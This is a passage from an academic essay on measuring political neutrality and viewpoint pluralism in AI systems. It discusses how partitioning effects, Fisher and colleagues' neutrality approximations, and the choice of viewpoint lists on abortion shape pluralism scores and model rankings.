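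The effect extends beyond probability judgments. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found it when people divided money among beneficiaries, spread pleasant experiences over time and chose from a menu. It was weaker in people with more relevant experience and in those with stronger preferences. The effect also persists when people can express uncertainty. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, participants gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number, and the list still influenced their answers.

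None of these experiments involved viewpoint lists or AI systems. They are most relevant to scores that rely on someone's estimate of how common or important each viewpoint is, for instance when no poll exists and an expert supplies the weights. An expert who sees five entries for one side and two for the other will probably give the side with five too much weight. The experiments also weaken one argument for procedural neutrality, because by the time people approve a list they have studied, their idea of a fair balance may already have shifted towards the list's. An organizer could check for this by showing different versions to different participants and comparing their judgments. The results for experience and strong preferences are somewhat reassuring, since negotiators on abortion would have plenty of both.

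### Whether approximate neutrality reaches the list

Fisher and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot be politically neutral. In their view, a speaker has to take some kind of position on every political topic, moderate views are political positions too, and saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. But they adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and propose eight ways to approximate it.

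Four of these apply to single responses. A system can refuse to answer, avoid the question by giving related facts, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label its answer as biased. Three apply to a system as a whole, which can treat all users and comparable topics alike, mirror each user's own leanings, or come with a description of its biases. The last is to offer many systems with different biases, so that users can choose among them or compare them.

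Presenting all reasonable viewpoints is essentially Overton pluralism, and it depends entirely on how the viewpoints are listed. Fisher and colleagues write the ideal response as a set of $m$ reasonable viewpoints. They acknowledge that what counts as reasonable is contentious but, like Sorensen and colleagues, give no rule for telling two viewpoints apart. Some of the other approximations also need a division. To treat comparable topics alike, someone must decide which topics are comparable, such as questions about Trump and questions about Obama. Fisher and colleagues' formula for diversity among systems requires the variance of the systems' answers to exceed a threshold, and variance depends on a distance measure. Only refusing and avoiding require no list of viewpoints, and a system that does either on every political question represents nobody's views.

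Their experiment also measures the type of answer a model gives rather than its coverage of viewpoints. They asked several models 150 political opinion questions, each in 20 formats, and GPT-4o labeled each response by the kind of approximation it used. Of GPT-4o's own responses, 99.3% received the label for presenting several reasonable viewpoints. Two people checked small samples of the labels and found 75% agreement. A response with two viewpoints could receive this label as easily as one with six, so the result is compatible with the much lower coverage scores in OvertonBench.

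Fisher and colleagues' transparency proposals are more useful for lists of viewpoints. They suggest a "political nutrition label" that breaks down a system's leanings by dimension, such as economic and social ideology, with different labels for different countries. They leave open what the label should include and whether governments, companies or users should decide. A similar label for a pluralism score could state who drew up the list, which positions they merged and who objected. It would let people who reject a merger see how much it changed the score, though it would not make the list neutral in any of the three senses.

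Fisher and colleagues also mention a more optimistic view, that a neutral justification may be possible for people who already accept certain values, such as tolerance. The same might be true of a list of viewpoints. If opponents on abortion agree that every side deserves a description it would recognize as its own, they share a reason to reject some lists, even if they agree on nothing else about the issue.

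### Equally arbitrary, or some plainly worse?

The results of Bertrand, Watanabe and Kleinberg show that equal treatment, logic and a few formal requirements don't single out one partition. Other reasons could still make some partitions less arbitrary than others. In an example of Huemer's, a stranger has a playing card in his pocket, and the chance that it is the four of clubs is 1/52. Someone could instead divide the possibilities into "three", "four" and "something else", then divide the fours into clubs and not clubs, treat the options at each step as equally likely, and arrive at 1/6. Hardly anyone finds this as reasonable as 1/52, even without a general theory of how to divide possibilities.

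Some viewpoint lists are just as bad. Suppose a list on abortion has three entries: legal until 20 weeks, legal until 21 weeks, and "either banned in all cases or legal throughout pregnancy". A response that argued only for a total ban would get credit for representing people who want no restrictions. None of the five rules would produce this list. The finest division keeps the two extremes apart, surveys would show their supporters giving opposite answers, neither camp would group itself with the other, no negotiator would agree to the list, and it's hard to think of a purpose the merger would serve. When rules with such different weaknesses all exclude a merger, a scorer can reject it without taking sides on abortion.

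The rules are much less consistent about whether abortion limits of 12 weeks and 24 weeks are one position or two, or whether an exception for rape makes a ban a different position. So although many lists are bad, the scorer has no neutral way to choose among the smaller number that are defensible, and the choice can change how systems rank. On a list with the entries "no limit", "legal up to a limit", "banned with exceptions" and "banned without exceptions", a system that covers only the two permissive positions ties with one that covers only the two bans. Merging either pair into one entry would put the system that covers the other pair ahead, and a person could defend any of these three lists in good faith.

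To challenge a ranking, a critic needs another list of viewpoints that serves the score's stated purpose at least as well as the original but changes the order. If the critic finds one, the scorer can't fairly dismiss it by calling the original list neutral.
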